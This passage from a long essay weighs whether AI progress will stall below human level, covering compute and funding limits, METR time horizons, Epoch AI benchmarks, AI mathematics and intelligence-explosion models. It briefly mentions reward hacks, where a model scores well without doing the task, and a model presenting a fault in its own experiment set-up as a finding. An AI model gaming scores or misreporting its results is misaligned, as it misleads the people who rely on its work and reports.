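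The leading companies' computing power has been growing faster than that. Our World in Data reports that the compute used to train notable models has risen about 4.3-fold a year since 2010, and Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* reports that OpenAI's computing power grew around fourfold a year in 2024 and 2025. A company can outgrow the world's supply only for a while, by taking a larger share of it. If a company with a tenth of all AI computing power keeps quadrupling each year while the total grows 2.5-fold, it will need every AI chip in the world in about five years. After that, it can grow only as fast as the total.

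Epoch AI's *Data Insights* found that in 2025 the main constraints on AI chip production were advanced packaging, which joins the parts of a chip together, and high-bandwidth memory. Given time, manufacturers can remove these bottlenecks by expanding both. Data centre construction is also uneven. By the time Cottier (2026) wrote *Largest AI Data Center*, the computing capacity of the largest AI data centre had doubled every seven months since August 2024. Cottier predicted that no site would beat the record by much until the second half of 2027, after which growth would return to trend. If so, anyone who watched only that record in early 2027 might mistake a temporary slowdown for a plateau.

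Electricity supply is harder to expand quickly. According to Asianet Newsable's *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030*, the International Energy Agency projected in November 2026 that data centres will use 1,000 terawatt-hours a year by 2030 under governments' stated policies, about twice the 485 terawatt-hours that Enlit World reported for 2025. AI accounts for about three quarters of the increase. The agency says slow grid connections and shortages of power equipment, chip packaging and memory are holding growth back, and it doubts that companies will build everything they have planned.

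If AI used between a quarter and a half of data-centre electricity in 2025, its consumption would grow by 20% to 35% a year on the agency's projection. OpenAI's power capacity tripled in 2025 while its computing power quadrupled, which suggests that chips do about a third more work per unit of electricity each year. On this rough calculation, the world's AI computing power would grow by a factor of about 1.6 to 1.8 a year until 2030, compared with a tripling in 2025. That would be a big slowdown, but even 1.6-fold growth would give about ten times as much computing power after five years.

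Raw computing power also understates what the chips can do. The capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year while raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold, according to Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*. Running more agents doesn't make the best model smarter, but it lets people use that model for much more work.

### Money

Money may run short before chips or electricity do. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* puts Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, or close to $40 billion a year, and finds that the company's compute spending is growing fourfold a year. Three more years at that rate would raise one company's spending to about $2.6 trillion a year. That is implausible, so spending growth will almost certainly slow before the end of the decade.

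The largest cloud companies have already had to raise money beyond their own income. In June 2026, Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reported that capital spending at Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle was on track to exceed their operating cash flow in the third quarter. In November, Reuters reported in *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges* that the biggest cloud companies were on course to issue more than $300 billion of bonds in 2026. The Bank of England warned that trouble in one part of this financing could easily spread to others.

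Revenue is growing too, but it doesn't yet cover the costs. OpenAI took in $10 billion in the third quarter, almost three times as much as a year earlier, but made an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen*. Fortune reported in December that OpenAI's annualised revenue had stayed at about $50 billion for two months. Two flat months are weak evidence, but investors who expect exponential growth could lose patience quickly.

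A financial crash would probably cause a pause. The existing chips would keep running, bankrupt companies would sell theirs cheaply, and researchers would go on looking for more efficient methods. After the dot-com crash of 2000, the internet kept growing even though many of the companies that had built it failed. AI of a given quality would probably keep getting cheaper. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reports that its price has been falling faster than that of any earlier transformative technology. A crash could easily delay human-level AI by several years, but the delay would be permanent only if investors stayed away even as the cost of trying again kept falling.

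Progress could also end because models are good enough for customers. In *When will language models be good enough?*, Raffel (2026) retells a story about aircraft by the writer Maciej Cegłowski. In the mid-1960s, after decades of ever faster planes, Boeing treated the 747 as a side project and put its main effort into a supersonic airliner. Passengers turned out not to need one, and airliners today fly at about the speed of the 747. Engineers could have built faster planes, but hardly anyone would have paid for the fuel.

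The most convincing economic argument for a lasting plateau is that demand for better AI will run out, because this doesn't depend on a shortage that somebody could fix. But the argument requires AI to become good enough for its users while it is still below human level. A faster plane saves a passenger a few hours, whereas a better AI model can do work that a company now pays an expensive person to do, so companies will have a reason to want better models until a model can do the whole job. Demand shows no sign of running out so far. Sevilla (2026), in *Is a compute crunch coming?*, finds that demand for tokens, the units in which companies sell the use of their models, seems to be growing much faster than supply.

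### LeCun's case against language models

Yann LeCun, a 2018 Turing Award winner and Meta's former chief AI scientist, thinks that language models will not reach human-level intelligence however much money companies spend on them. In a talk at Brown University in April 2026, he said that the industry had invested hundreds of billions of dollars on the assumption that they would, and added, "It's complete BS" (Brown University, 2026).

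LeCun's main argument is that language models don't understand the physical world. In Seoul in October, he said that they capture the knowledge in text, images and video but have no reliable grasp of cause and effect. *Yann LeCun sees Korea edge in AI's shift to physical world* (Jo, 2026) reports that he likes to contrast AI that can prove mathematical theorems and pass professional exams with robots that struggle with household tasks a 10-year-old can do without training. His company, AMI Labs, is working on "world models", which predict how the world will change in response to an action. A machine with a good world model could simulate several plans before acting and choose the one that leads to its goal.

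LeCun backs this up with a calculation that DoNews (2026) reported. The 20 to 30 trillion tokens used to train a large model are nearly all the public text on the internet. At three bytes each, they come to somewhat less than 100 terabytes. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, during which the optic nerve has carried about 2 megabytes a second, for a total of about 115 terabytes. The child has therefore taken in as much raw data through sight alone as the model has from text. LeCun concludes that we will never reach human-level AI by training only on text.

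LeCun's comparison is striking but proves less than he wants. Bytes measure storage, and much of what a child sees in one second is the same as in the second before. Children who are blind from birth grow up to be as intelligent as anyone else, though they learn about the world through touch and movement. The leading models also no longer learn only from text, but from images and from practice on problems with checkable answers. LeCun may still be right that this broader training isn't enough, but his calculation doesn't account for it.

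LeCun also made an exception for mathematics and software development when he said in Seoul that AI merely replays accumulated human knowledge, according to iNews24 (2026). AI researchers do much of their work in those two fields, so the exception leaves plenty of room for recursive self-improvement.

LeCun's newest evidence may even count against a plateau. *Yann LeCun tient peut-être la preuve* (Cadot, 2026) reports that, in a study LeCun and Randall Balestriero published in October 2026, a small model with good data formed a better picture of the world than a language model 660 times its size. A better internal picture doesn't necessarily mean better work, so the study doesn't yet show that small models can replace large ones. If they can, shortages of chips, electricity and money matter much less, and progress might speed up.

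He comes closer than any of the accelerationists discussed earlier to both demanding speed and believing that progress will hit a ceiling. He opposes slowing AI development and dismisses AI takeover as science fiction. But the ceiling he predicts applies to a method he considers outdated, and he has raised over $1 billion to build its replacement. His reassurance is based instead on his view that AI develops gradually in many areas at once and that developers can make it safe.

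### Byrnes and learning on the job

Steven Byrnes makes the most detailed argument about what language models lack. People keep learning after they start a job, but a model's weights, the billions of numbers that store what it learned in training, normally stay fixed once customers start using it. The model can read documents and take notes, but when the conversation ends it loses anything that nobody saved. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* compares this to anterograde amnesia, the inability to form new long-term memories.

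Researchers call the missing ability continual learning, and they disagree about how much it matters. In June 2025, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel called its absence a "huge huge problem" that nobody would solve within a few years, and Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, agreed. Anthropic's Dario Amodei thought it might be easier than it looked. His colleague Sholto Douglas predicted a satisfying solution in 2026, according to Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn*.

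Byrnes thinks much of this debate wrongly treats continual learning as a problem of memory. In *You can't imitation learn how to continual learn*, he distinguishes keeping track of information from building new knowledge. He argues that no system of notes could turn a 15-year-old into a world expert without twenty years of learning. If a group of human geniuses were sealed in a data centre for the equivalent of 100 years, he thinks they would develop new sciences and schools of philosophy. He doubts that a group of language models with fixed weights could do the same.

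To explain why, Byrnes imagines giving a textbook on linear algebra, the mathematics of grids of numbers called matrices, to a model that has never seen any. To produce each token, the model passes what it has read through a fixed number of layers, and each layer can build only on the results of earlier ones. But understanding an advanced idea such as an eigenvector requires understanding matrix multiplication, which requires knowing what a matrix is, and so on for more steps than there are layers. A student's brain changes over several weeks of study, until matrices feel familiar and she can build on them. The model's weights never change, so it processes the book "with fresh eyes" for every new token. Writing notes to itself doesn't help, because it would understand them no better than the book.

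A reader of the post objected that notes can help a great deal. A model could work out a difficult idea in its last layers and write it down in simple words that its first layers would understand immediately on the next pass. Reinforcement learning could train models to write notes that suit them. The reader admitted that this might be messy and inefficient, but said that the human discovery of linear algebra was too. He added that AI research may not require such deep new ideas, since many easy improvements that use known concepts remain.

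An experiment could settle much of this. Someone could train a model on text without any linear algebra, then give it linear algebra textbooks and set it problems that go beyond them. Byrnes is confident that the model would fail, but he says nobody has tried this. His indirect evidence is that companies still spend billions of dollars a year on training data, that models do worse on unusual private software than on familiar problems, and that mathematicians had not yet seen models invent useful new concepts. The last point needs regular checking now that AI is proving theorems, although proving a hard theorem doesn't always require inventing a concept as useful as the matrix.

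Ordinary engineering may also go further than Byrnes expects. The AI research newsletter Interconnects calls continual learning, as Patel describes it, a "systems problem" that developers can solve by giving models better access to the right information. *When Memories Get Good* predicts that better notes and memory will make models much more useful over 2026 and 2027 without a theoretical breakthrough. Changing a model's weights during use is harder, because networks that keep training tend to forget old skills and can gradually lose the ability to learn new ones. Still, a commenter on Byrnes's post pointed to a method the company Sakana published in February 2026 that almost instantly turns a document into a small change to a model's weights. Byrnes didn't think it counted as real continual learning.

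Even if a model never learns on the job, its successors can know more. Every few months, companies train new models on fresh data, which may include records of earlier models' mistakes. This is a slow way to learn, and it doesn't help a customer who needs the model to understand her business within days. The lack of continual learning therefore limits what each model can do, but it doesn't stop AI from improving over several years.

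Patel and Byrnes both treat the gap as temporary. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* (2025), Patel argues that companies make little use of AI outside coding because the models lack essential abilities, and that blaming slow adoption is just an excuse. He still expects true AGI within a decade or two. Byrnes expects that somebody will eventually invent real continual learning. He doubts that language models will scale to superintelligence, but warns readers not to take his post as an argument that they can't.

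In 2023 Byrnes called people with his view "LLM plateau-ists", after large language models. In June 2026 he stood by the view but said he regretted the word "plateau". He pointed out that chess programs are still improving, and that each new version of Stockfish, one of the strongest, easily beats the one before, yet no chess program is going to take over the world. Language models might likewise keep getting better at many things while remaining bad at a few that matter enormously. Their scores on most tests would then keep rising, so steady progress on tests can't prove him wrong.

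He has never found this view reassuring. He thinks ten or twenty years is more than enough time for researchers to invent a new technique, or develop a neglected one, and scale it up. AI today is very different from AI twenty years ago. He also estimates that a human brain does fewer calculations per second than a single good AI chip, so a method that learned as efficiently as a brain might need no more hardware than companies already own. If language models stall, companies will still have those chips to use on another method.

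## What measurements of AI progress show

If a shortage of text, chips or money had already stopped AI from improving, new models would hardly beat the ones before them. To check this, METR measures how long people need for the tasks AI can do, Epoch AI combines the results of many tests into one score, and other researchers look at whether AI has achieved anything that people had tried and failed to do. As of December 2026, none of this evidence shows that progress has levelled off, although AI does much worse at ordinary office work than its best results suggest.

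### How METR estimates time horizons

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Bloom, Broadley and colleagues, 2025) proposed a measure in units of human time, because a score of 80% on an exam doesn't show what work a model can do. A model's 50% time horizon is how long skilled people take to do tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. The model's own working time is a separate quantity and is usually several times shorter.

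METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure. METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity to do most of the tasks as fast as they can, and averages the times of those who succeed. An AI agent then attempts each task six times. Staff check suspicious runs for "reward hacks", in which a model gets a good score without doing the task. Finally, METR fits a curve to the results. If t is the human time for a task and h is the model's time horizon, the model's chance of success is

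P = 1 / (1 + (t/h)ᵝ)

where β describes how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance is one half. Suppose h is eight hours and β is 1. The model then has an 80% chance of completing a two-hour task, but it reaches 99% only on tasks of about five minutes. A model with an impressive time horizon can therefore still fail quite often at short jobs.

The following estimates come from METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), except for the last, which Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives:

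| Model | Released | 50% time horizon | Range of uncertainty |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 0.5 to 1.8 hours |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2 hours | 1.2 to 3.4 hours |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |

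In January 2026, METR estimated that the longest time horizon had doubled every 196 days since 2019, or about every seven months. Since 2023 it had doubled every 131 days, and since 2024 every 89 days. *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct* (Williams, 2026) cites METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), for a doubling time of three to four months since 2024. Doubling every seven months multiplies the time horizon by about 3.3 in a year, while doubling every three and a half months multiplies it by nearly 11. The doubling time has become shorter, whereas it should be getting longer if progress were levelling off.

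The trend can't rule out a later plateau. A curve that eventually flattens looks almost exactly like an exponential early on, and METR declines to fit a flattening curve because tiny changes in the data would produce very different ceilings.

### What the time horizon misses

Unlike most jobs, METR's tasks are self-contained, come with clear instructions, and can be scored by a program. A two-hour task is one that a new hire or a freelancer could do in two hours, rather than someone who already knows the project. METR has found similar exponential trends outside software, but from very different starting levels. It has also found that AI agents do worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judge the whole result instead of running an automatic check. In the original study, no model succeeded at more than 30% of the messier half of the tasks, according to Transformer's *Against the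 METR graph*.

The choice of tasks also affects the trend. When METR revised its collection in January 2026, increasing it from 170 tasks to 228, its estimate of the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, even though the models were mostly the same.

Some doublings of the time horizon are also easier than others. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) re-analysed results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises evenly with each doubling of human time. Tasks that take humans 30 minutes were barely harder for AI than tasks that take two minutes. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases, and some of the rapid growth of 2024 was easier than it looked. But growth continued after models had passed this easy range. From Claude 3.7 Sonnet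 to Claude Opus 4.6, the time horizon rose twelvefold in about a year, doubling in a little under three and a half months on average.

The most serious problem is that METR has been running out of hard tasks. The January collection had only 31 tasks that take people eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on just five of them and estimated the rest. When a model completes nearly every task, the task length at which it would fail half the time has to be calculated from a handful of tasks, which is why the range for Claude Opus 4.6 runs from 5.3 to 66 hours. In May 2026 METR added a warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. For the strongest models of last summer, the graph could hardly have shown whether progress had stalled or the task length had doubled again.

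METR's November update adds much longer tasks and some open-ended ones. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that some abilities are still growing exponentially, but that models remain weaker at work that calls for judgement, such as scoring philosophical arguments, where they did worse than people. METR also asked models to design new tests of AI, and its researchers marked the designs. Newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 were rated "borderline above the bar", whereas the models of a year earlier had been "clearly below the bar". That is a low level of skill, but it is an improvement in work that no program can check.

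### Epoch AI's Capabilities Index

The Epoch Capabilities Index avoids depending on any one set of tasks by combining many benchmarks. The statistical idea comes from educational testing, and Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) spells it out for a similar index of mathematics tests. Each model has an ability θ, and each question has a difficulty b and a slope a, which describes how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. The chance that the model answers correctly is

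P = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

A computer then finds the abilities, difficulties and slopes that fit all the results best. This makes it possible to compare two models that never took the same test, as long as other models took both tests. A harder benchmark can also replace one that models have mastered.

On this scale, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, scores about 130, and GPT-5, from August 2025, scores about 150. Bogaart and colleagues report that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174 in November 2026; the previous record was 169. The record rose by about 18 points a year up to GPT-5 and about 19 points a year after it. These figures show no sign of a slowdown, and METR found in a separate study of Anthropic that the company's models were improving about twice as fast as before.

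In April 2026, Epoch AI tested more formally whether the pace of progress had changed. It fitted eight kinds of curve to the early data from the Capabilities Index, METR's time horizons, the mathematics index and WeirdML V2, a set of unusual machine-learning problems, and checked which best predicted the later data. On the first three, the best description was one straight line for ordinary models and a second for reasoning models. The second line started higher and rose two to three times as fast. WeirdML V2 showed steady progress but no acceleration. It allows a model only five attempts and no outside tools, conditions that companies have not trained for much. It also has only about a year of results from before reasoning models, so the test might have missed a change of pace.

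The three measures on which progress sped up consist largely of programming and mathematics, where a computer can check answers. Epoch AI warns that progress in other abilities may not have sped up in the same way. The scores are also inexact. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* lists GPT-6 Astra at 166 points, but the same model had 169 by November, so a difference of two or three points between rival models is weak evidence that one is better.

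Lewis (2026) raises a deeper objection in *General capability*, arguing that AI ability has no scale on which one point always means the same amount of improvement, the way one degree Celsius always means the same amount of warming. Without such a scale, we can't say whether AI progress is speeding up or slowing down. Lewis is probably right, and his point weakens claims of acceleration as much as claims of a slowdown. It matters less for the simplest plateau claim, that new models have stopped being better than old ones, because we can test that by ranking the models without knowing how big each improvement was. On both METR's measure and Epoch AI's, new models keep moving to the top of the ranking.

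### Three earlier claims of a wall

People have said several times before that AI progress was hitting a wall. In March 2022 the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus published *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall* in the magazine *Nautilus*. He began with a failed prediction by Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, who had said in 2016 that hospitals should stop training radiologists because AI would outperform them within five years. Marcus observed that language models made things up and misunderstood simple situations. He cited research in which models larger than GPT-3 had stopped improving much in areas such as truthfulness and common sense. He warned that scaling laws were only observations and might stop holding. He recommended combining neural networks with the explicit rules and symbols of older AI.

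ChatGPT appeared eight months later and GPT-4 the following March. As the table above shows, GPT-4 could manage software tasks of three or four minutes, and within three years its successors could manage tasks of about twelve hours. Marcus's advice to build hybrid systems has held up better than the claim in his title. Today's agents write and run programs, and mathematicians check AI's proofs with software that follows strict logical rules. But these hybrids grew out of the large language models he doubted.

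The reports of late 2024 were based on better evidence. *The Information* reported in November that Orion, OpenAI's next big model, had improved less over GPT-4 than GPT-4 had over GPT-3. Reuters reported that Ilya Sutskever, who had championed scaling at OpenAI, thought the gains from larger pretraining runs had levelled off. Marc Andreessen spoke that month of a ceiling shared by AI models. The observation was probably correct for pretraining. OpenAI eventually released Orion as GPT-4.5, which did not change the trend much.

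By then OpenAI had already released its first reasoning model. The mistake was to treat the limits of one method as the limits of AI just as another method was taking over. The reasoning models that followed are the ones on Epoch AI's steeper line.

After GPT-5's release in August 2025, Sriram Krishnan and others treated the model as evidence against imminent AGI because it seemed only a small step beyond o3. By METR's later estimates, GPT-5's time horizon was about 1.8 times that of o3, released less than four months earlier. At the average pace since 2019, the time horizon would have grown by a factor of about 1.5 over those months, and at the faster pace since 2024 it would have slightly more than doubled. GPT-5 was therefore ahead of the long-run trend and somewhat behind the recent one.

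Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, came close to this reading at the time in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*. He judged that progress on software tasks in 2025 had been somewhat faster than the historical rate, but without a very large jump, even though companies had greatly expanded reinforcement learning and trained much bigger models. He had thought that AI might reach an eight-hour time horizon by then. When it didn't, he moved his AGI forecast somewhat later but did not conclude that progress was ending. Claude Opus 4.6 passed eight hours six months after GPT-5, on METR's central estimate.

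A disappointing release is weak evidence of a plateau, since the disappointments of 2024 and 2025 both came while the measured trend was getting steeper. The next prediction of a plateau could still be right, even though three have failed.

### What AI achieved in mathematics in 2026

The most direct evidence on whether AI progress will level off below human level comes from mathematics. Tier 4 of FrontierMath, Epoch AI's collection of difficult problems, contains the hardest ones, which are close to research. When Epoch AI launched the tier in July 2025, the best AI score was about 5%. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a revised version and solved its last problem that no AI had solved, as QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* Epoch AI then declared the tier saturated, meaning too easy to compare the strongest models.

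Exam problems have known answers, but AI has also helped to solve a problem that no one had solved before. In November 2026 a mathematician at Anthropic, working with Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis, which generations of the world's best mathematicians had tried to prove. Williams reports that others have independently verified the proof, and thinks it may be the most important advance in mathematics in a century. Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859 that the points where a certain function, the zeta function, equals zero all lie on a single line, apart from some well-understood exceptions. This implies that the prime numbers are spread about as evenly among the other numbers as they could be.

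The Riemann hypothesis is one of the Millennium Prize problems, for each of which the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million in 2000. AI had already produced a computer-checked proof of another one in September. Williams's account is useful here because he is generally sceptical that superintelligence is close.

These results rule out the idea that language models must stay below the best people in every field. Yann LeCun had made an exception for mathematics in his view that AI merely replays human knowledge, and that exception is now a large one. A mathematician worked with Claude on the Riemann hypothesis, so that proof is evidence of what the two could do together. Riemann had also already stated the problem, so Claude did not have to find a question worth asking. The results make it harder to maintain Steven Byrnes's doubt about whether models can build useful new concepts, but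 they do not settle it.

### How well forecasters have done

Forecasters have often underestimated AI in mathematics and software. In a 2022 tournament, superforecasters, people with a record of accurate prediction, gave AI a 2.3% chance of a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. AI achieved one in July 2025. This is strong evidence against the view of AI behind their forecast, though it doesn't prove that they were bad at their job, because events with a 2.3% chance happen about once in 43 times. If someone else had given the same event a 30% chance, the result should multiply the odds we give that person's view, relative to the superforecasters' view, by about 13.

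People who expect fast progress have also underestimated it. On 14 January 2026, Cotra predicted that the longest time horizon at the end of the year would be about 24 hours, with a low guess of 15 and a high guess of 40. Claude Opus 4.6 came out about three weeks later with an estimated time horizon of 12 hours, and by early March she thought her forecast "much too conservative". She didn't take the exact figure literally because the uncertainty was so large. Williams notes that a scenario Daniel Kokotajlo wrote in 2021 about AI up to 2026 has held up surprisingly well.

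Forecasters have also overestimated AI progress. Hinton did so about radiologists, and Greenblatt had thought faster progress possible in 2025 than occurred. Overestimates often concern how soon AI will do a whole job, whereas underestimates mostly concern well-defined tests. The forecasting record is therefore a good reason to distrust anyone who says that the next benchmark is out of reach, but a weaker guide to when AI will replace an analyst.

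### The best evidence of a shortfall

The best evidence that AI is still well below human level comes from Epoch AI, which tested models on its own staff's work. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes the first round. Epoch AI gave models tasks that its employees do regularly, such as planning research and designing graphics, along with the same background information and tools that employees have. It then marked the output against the requirements an employee would have to meet. A score of 100% would mean that Epoch AI could hand the task over to AI. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra did best, with an average of 65%.

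In one task, GPT-6 Astra had to run a small experiment on other AI models. It set the limit on the length of their output too low, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. GPT-6 Astra then presented this fault in its own set-up as an important finding about what the models could do. A good junior researcher would probably have been suspicious of the result. In another task, Fable 5.1 had plenty of examples of Epoch AI's style to copy, but still put far too much information into a chart.

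The second round, in November 2026, covered six models. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that none of them met the employee standard on any task, though two Claude models reached the level of a hired contractor at analysing a data centre. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, and Fable 5.2 scored 17 points higher, although the two roughly tie on the Capabilities Index. On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempt and had trouble picking out the key findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people.

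AI companies have found similar gaps in their own work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describes how the company's coding agents perform on its staff's research tasks. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that the agents completed 46% of tasks that take people two to four hours. They succeeded at 79% of jobs checking on training runs, but failed at 75% of the complex coding tasks for inference, the software that runs finished models. On this evidence, the agents' 50% time horizon for OpenAI's research is under four hours, while METR's cleaner tasks had already become too easy to measure the best models.

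Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, calculates a far larger gap at 80% reliability. Time horizons extrapolated from benchmarks are, by his calculation, 33 times longer for OpenAI's models and 41 times longer for Google's than time horizons based on the companies' internal data for the same models. He also finds that OpenAI's internal time horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than the extrapolations implied.

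Naam's comparison is a good reason not to read METR's graph as a forecast of automated jobs, but the 80% threshold exaggerates the gap. Some tasks staff give to AI may be impossible, an objection Naam discusses. If one task in five were impossible for reasons unrelated to its length, a perfect model would only just reach 80%, and a very good but imperfect one would have an 80% time horizon of zero. His finding of slow growth is more worrying for people who expect rapid progress, although it covers only four months at one company.

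### Superhuman mathematics and substandard office work

AI can help prove the Riemann hypothesis and still misread a failed experiment, partly because a computer can check a proof step by step. This makes proofs well suited to reinforcement learning, and it also helps once the model is in use. Suppose a model has a 1% chance of finding a valid proof on each attempt. If it makes 500 independent attempts and a checker discards the failures before anyone sees them, it has a 99.3% chance of ending up with a valid proof.

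An office has no such checker for a research plan or a chart. The model could make 500 charts, but someone would have to choose the best one, and models that rate their own output above better human work can't yet be trusted to choose. So the employer usually gets the first or second attempt, with its mistakes.

Partial success is also less useful in office work than in mathematics, because a mathematician can take one good idea from a page of bad ones, while a report with one serious error goes back to the writer. Small errors compound here as they do in long chains of steps. A model that meets each of 20 independent requirements 82% of the time meets all of them only about 2% of the time, but at 97% it would meet them all about 54% of the time. Real requirements are not independent, and the last few may be much harder to meet than the rest. Even so, Fable 5.1 already made acceptable basic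 charts in a single try most of the time, so Hong and colleagues dropped that task from the test, and Epoch AI now partly automates it.

The mathematical results show that AI can exceed the best people in a field, so there is no general barrier at human level. But the office results show that AI can't yet do the full range of human cognitive work, so it remains below human level if the term means doing all of that work. It would also fail Shane Legg's lower test for minimal AGI if ordinary analysts' work counts as something most people can do.

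A plateau below human level would require progress to stop, not just fall short, in work that nobody can check automatically. Few measurements of that progress exist, and their results are mixed. Claude Fable's average rose from 65% in Epoch AI's October round to 82% in November, while OpenAI's Astra stayed at 65%. METR's researchers saw models' test designs improve from clearly inadequate to borderline acceptable within a year.

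## Whether AI that does AI research rules out a plateau

AI companies increasingly use their own models to write code, run experiments and prepare training data for the next models. If this speeds up progress, and the resulting models are even better at AI research, this recursive self-improvement might outweigh the diminishing returns and shortages that could otherwise make AI progress level off. Even the simplest mathematical model of this loop has a wide range of outcomes between runaway acceleration and petering out, though people often talk as if those were the only two possibilities.

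### A simple model of the loop

Let S be the quality of AI software, measured by how much research a fixed stock of chips can do with it. Let I be all the research effort that has gone into the software so far, and suppose that

S = Iʳ

If r is 1, doubling the total effort doubles the quality. If r is 0.5, doubling the quality takes four times the effort. Now let AI do all the research. Better software gets more research out of the same chips, so effort builds up at the rate S:

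dI/dt = S = Iʳ

When r is 1, effort and quality both grow exponentially, at a constant percentage rate. When r is above 1, the percentage rate keeps rising and the equation reaches infinity at a finite time. For example, if r = 2 and I starts at 1, the solution is I = 1/(1 − t), which is infinite at t = 1. When r is below 1, the software keeps improving, but at a falling percentage rate.

When r = 0.5, the equation becomes dI/dt = √I, and if I starts at 1, the solution is I = (1 + t/2)². Since S is the square root of I, S = 1 + t/2. The software improves by the same amount every year because the growing AI workforce exactly offsets the growing difficulty of the research.

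The table shows S for four values of r, with the time scale adjusted so that every row starts out improving at the same speed. The years are only for illustration.

| r | Start | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Year 5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| 0.8 | 1 | 2.4 | 5.1 | 9.4 | 16 | 26 |
| 1 | 1 | 2.7 | 7.4 | 20 | 55 | 148 |
| 1.25 | 1 | 3.1 | 13 | 98 | 3,125 | infinite |

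A weak loop therefore rules out an explosion but doesn't cause a plateau. In this model, software levels off only if there is a limit to how good it can get on a given chip (a ceiling on S), and we can't infer that limit from r.

A weak loop can still look much like a plateau. Suppose that AI's test scores go up one step each time S doubles. If S grows in a straight line, those steps come after 1, 3, 7 and 15 years. An impatient observer would probably say that progress had stopped. With r = 0.1, software would be about 1.5 times as good after five years and only about twice as good after a hundred.

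The straight line applies only once companies stop adding chips, and they are still adding them. If the stock of chips doing research grows by a steady percentage each year, software also settles into steady exponential growth, even with r below 1. At r = 0.5, software eventually improves at the same percentage rate as the stock of chips. If that stock grew 1.6-fold a year, the low end of the earlier rough estimate for the years to 2030, software would eventually improve 1.6-fold a year too.

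### Estimates of r

Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson looked for evidence on r in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). In the model, r is the number of times quality doubles each time cumulative effort doubles, so they compared how fast the two had grown. They measured software progress by how much less computing power a system needs to perform equally well. Epoch AI had estimated that the training efficiency of language models doubled about every 8 months from 2012 to 2023. Another analysis found that the amount of text a model of given quality could handle per dollar doubled every 3.6 months, though cheaper chips and lower profit margins explain some of that. Eth and Davidson settled on a doubling time of about 6 months for efficiency in both training and running models.

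They estimated research effort from the number of researchers in the field, and concluded that software has probably improved faster than effort has grown. That puts r above 1, so AI that fully automated AI research would probably set off an intelligence explosion even with no new chips.

A doubling every six months is a fourfold gain each year, so r is above 1 unless research effort also grew fourfold a year. The margin may be smaller than it looks, because researchers were also getting much more computing power for experiments in those years. If the extra experiments contributed to the progress, the number of researchers understates the effort behind it, and multiplying the researchers alone would achieve less than the estimate suggests. Eth and Davidson treat the limited compute for experiments as a major obstacle, but they think there are plausible ways around it, since better algorithms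 also reduce the compute each experiment needs.

Their evidence also includes plateaus. Among algorithms of all kinds run on very large datasets, about a quarter doubled in efficiency in less than a year on average, but close to half hardly improved over several decades. AI software has been in the fast group so far, but nobody has shown that it must stay there.

In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), the philosopher Toby Ord explains the strength of the loop using a standard equation from growth economics with two exponents, λ and β. Researchers working at the same time duplicate some of one another's work, so doubling their number multiplies the pace by 2 to the power λ, where λ is at most 1. Ideas also get harder to find, so each doubling of software quality divides the pace of further percentage gains by 2 to the power β. Since doubling the quality of AI software also doubles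 the AI workforce, growth speeds up if λ is greater than β and slows down if it is smaller. In the simple model above, λ is 1 and r is 1/β.

### The time each cycle takes

Ord's main point is that equations like these leave out the time each loop takes, which he calls the generation time. A company has to design, train and test a model before that model can help build the next one. If each generation takes six months, twenty generations take ten years, however big the improvements are. Growth can still be faster than exponential, but it can't reach infinity in a finite time.

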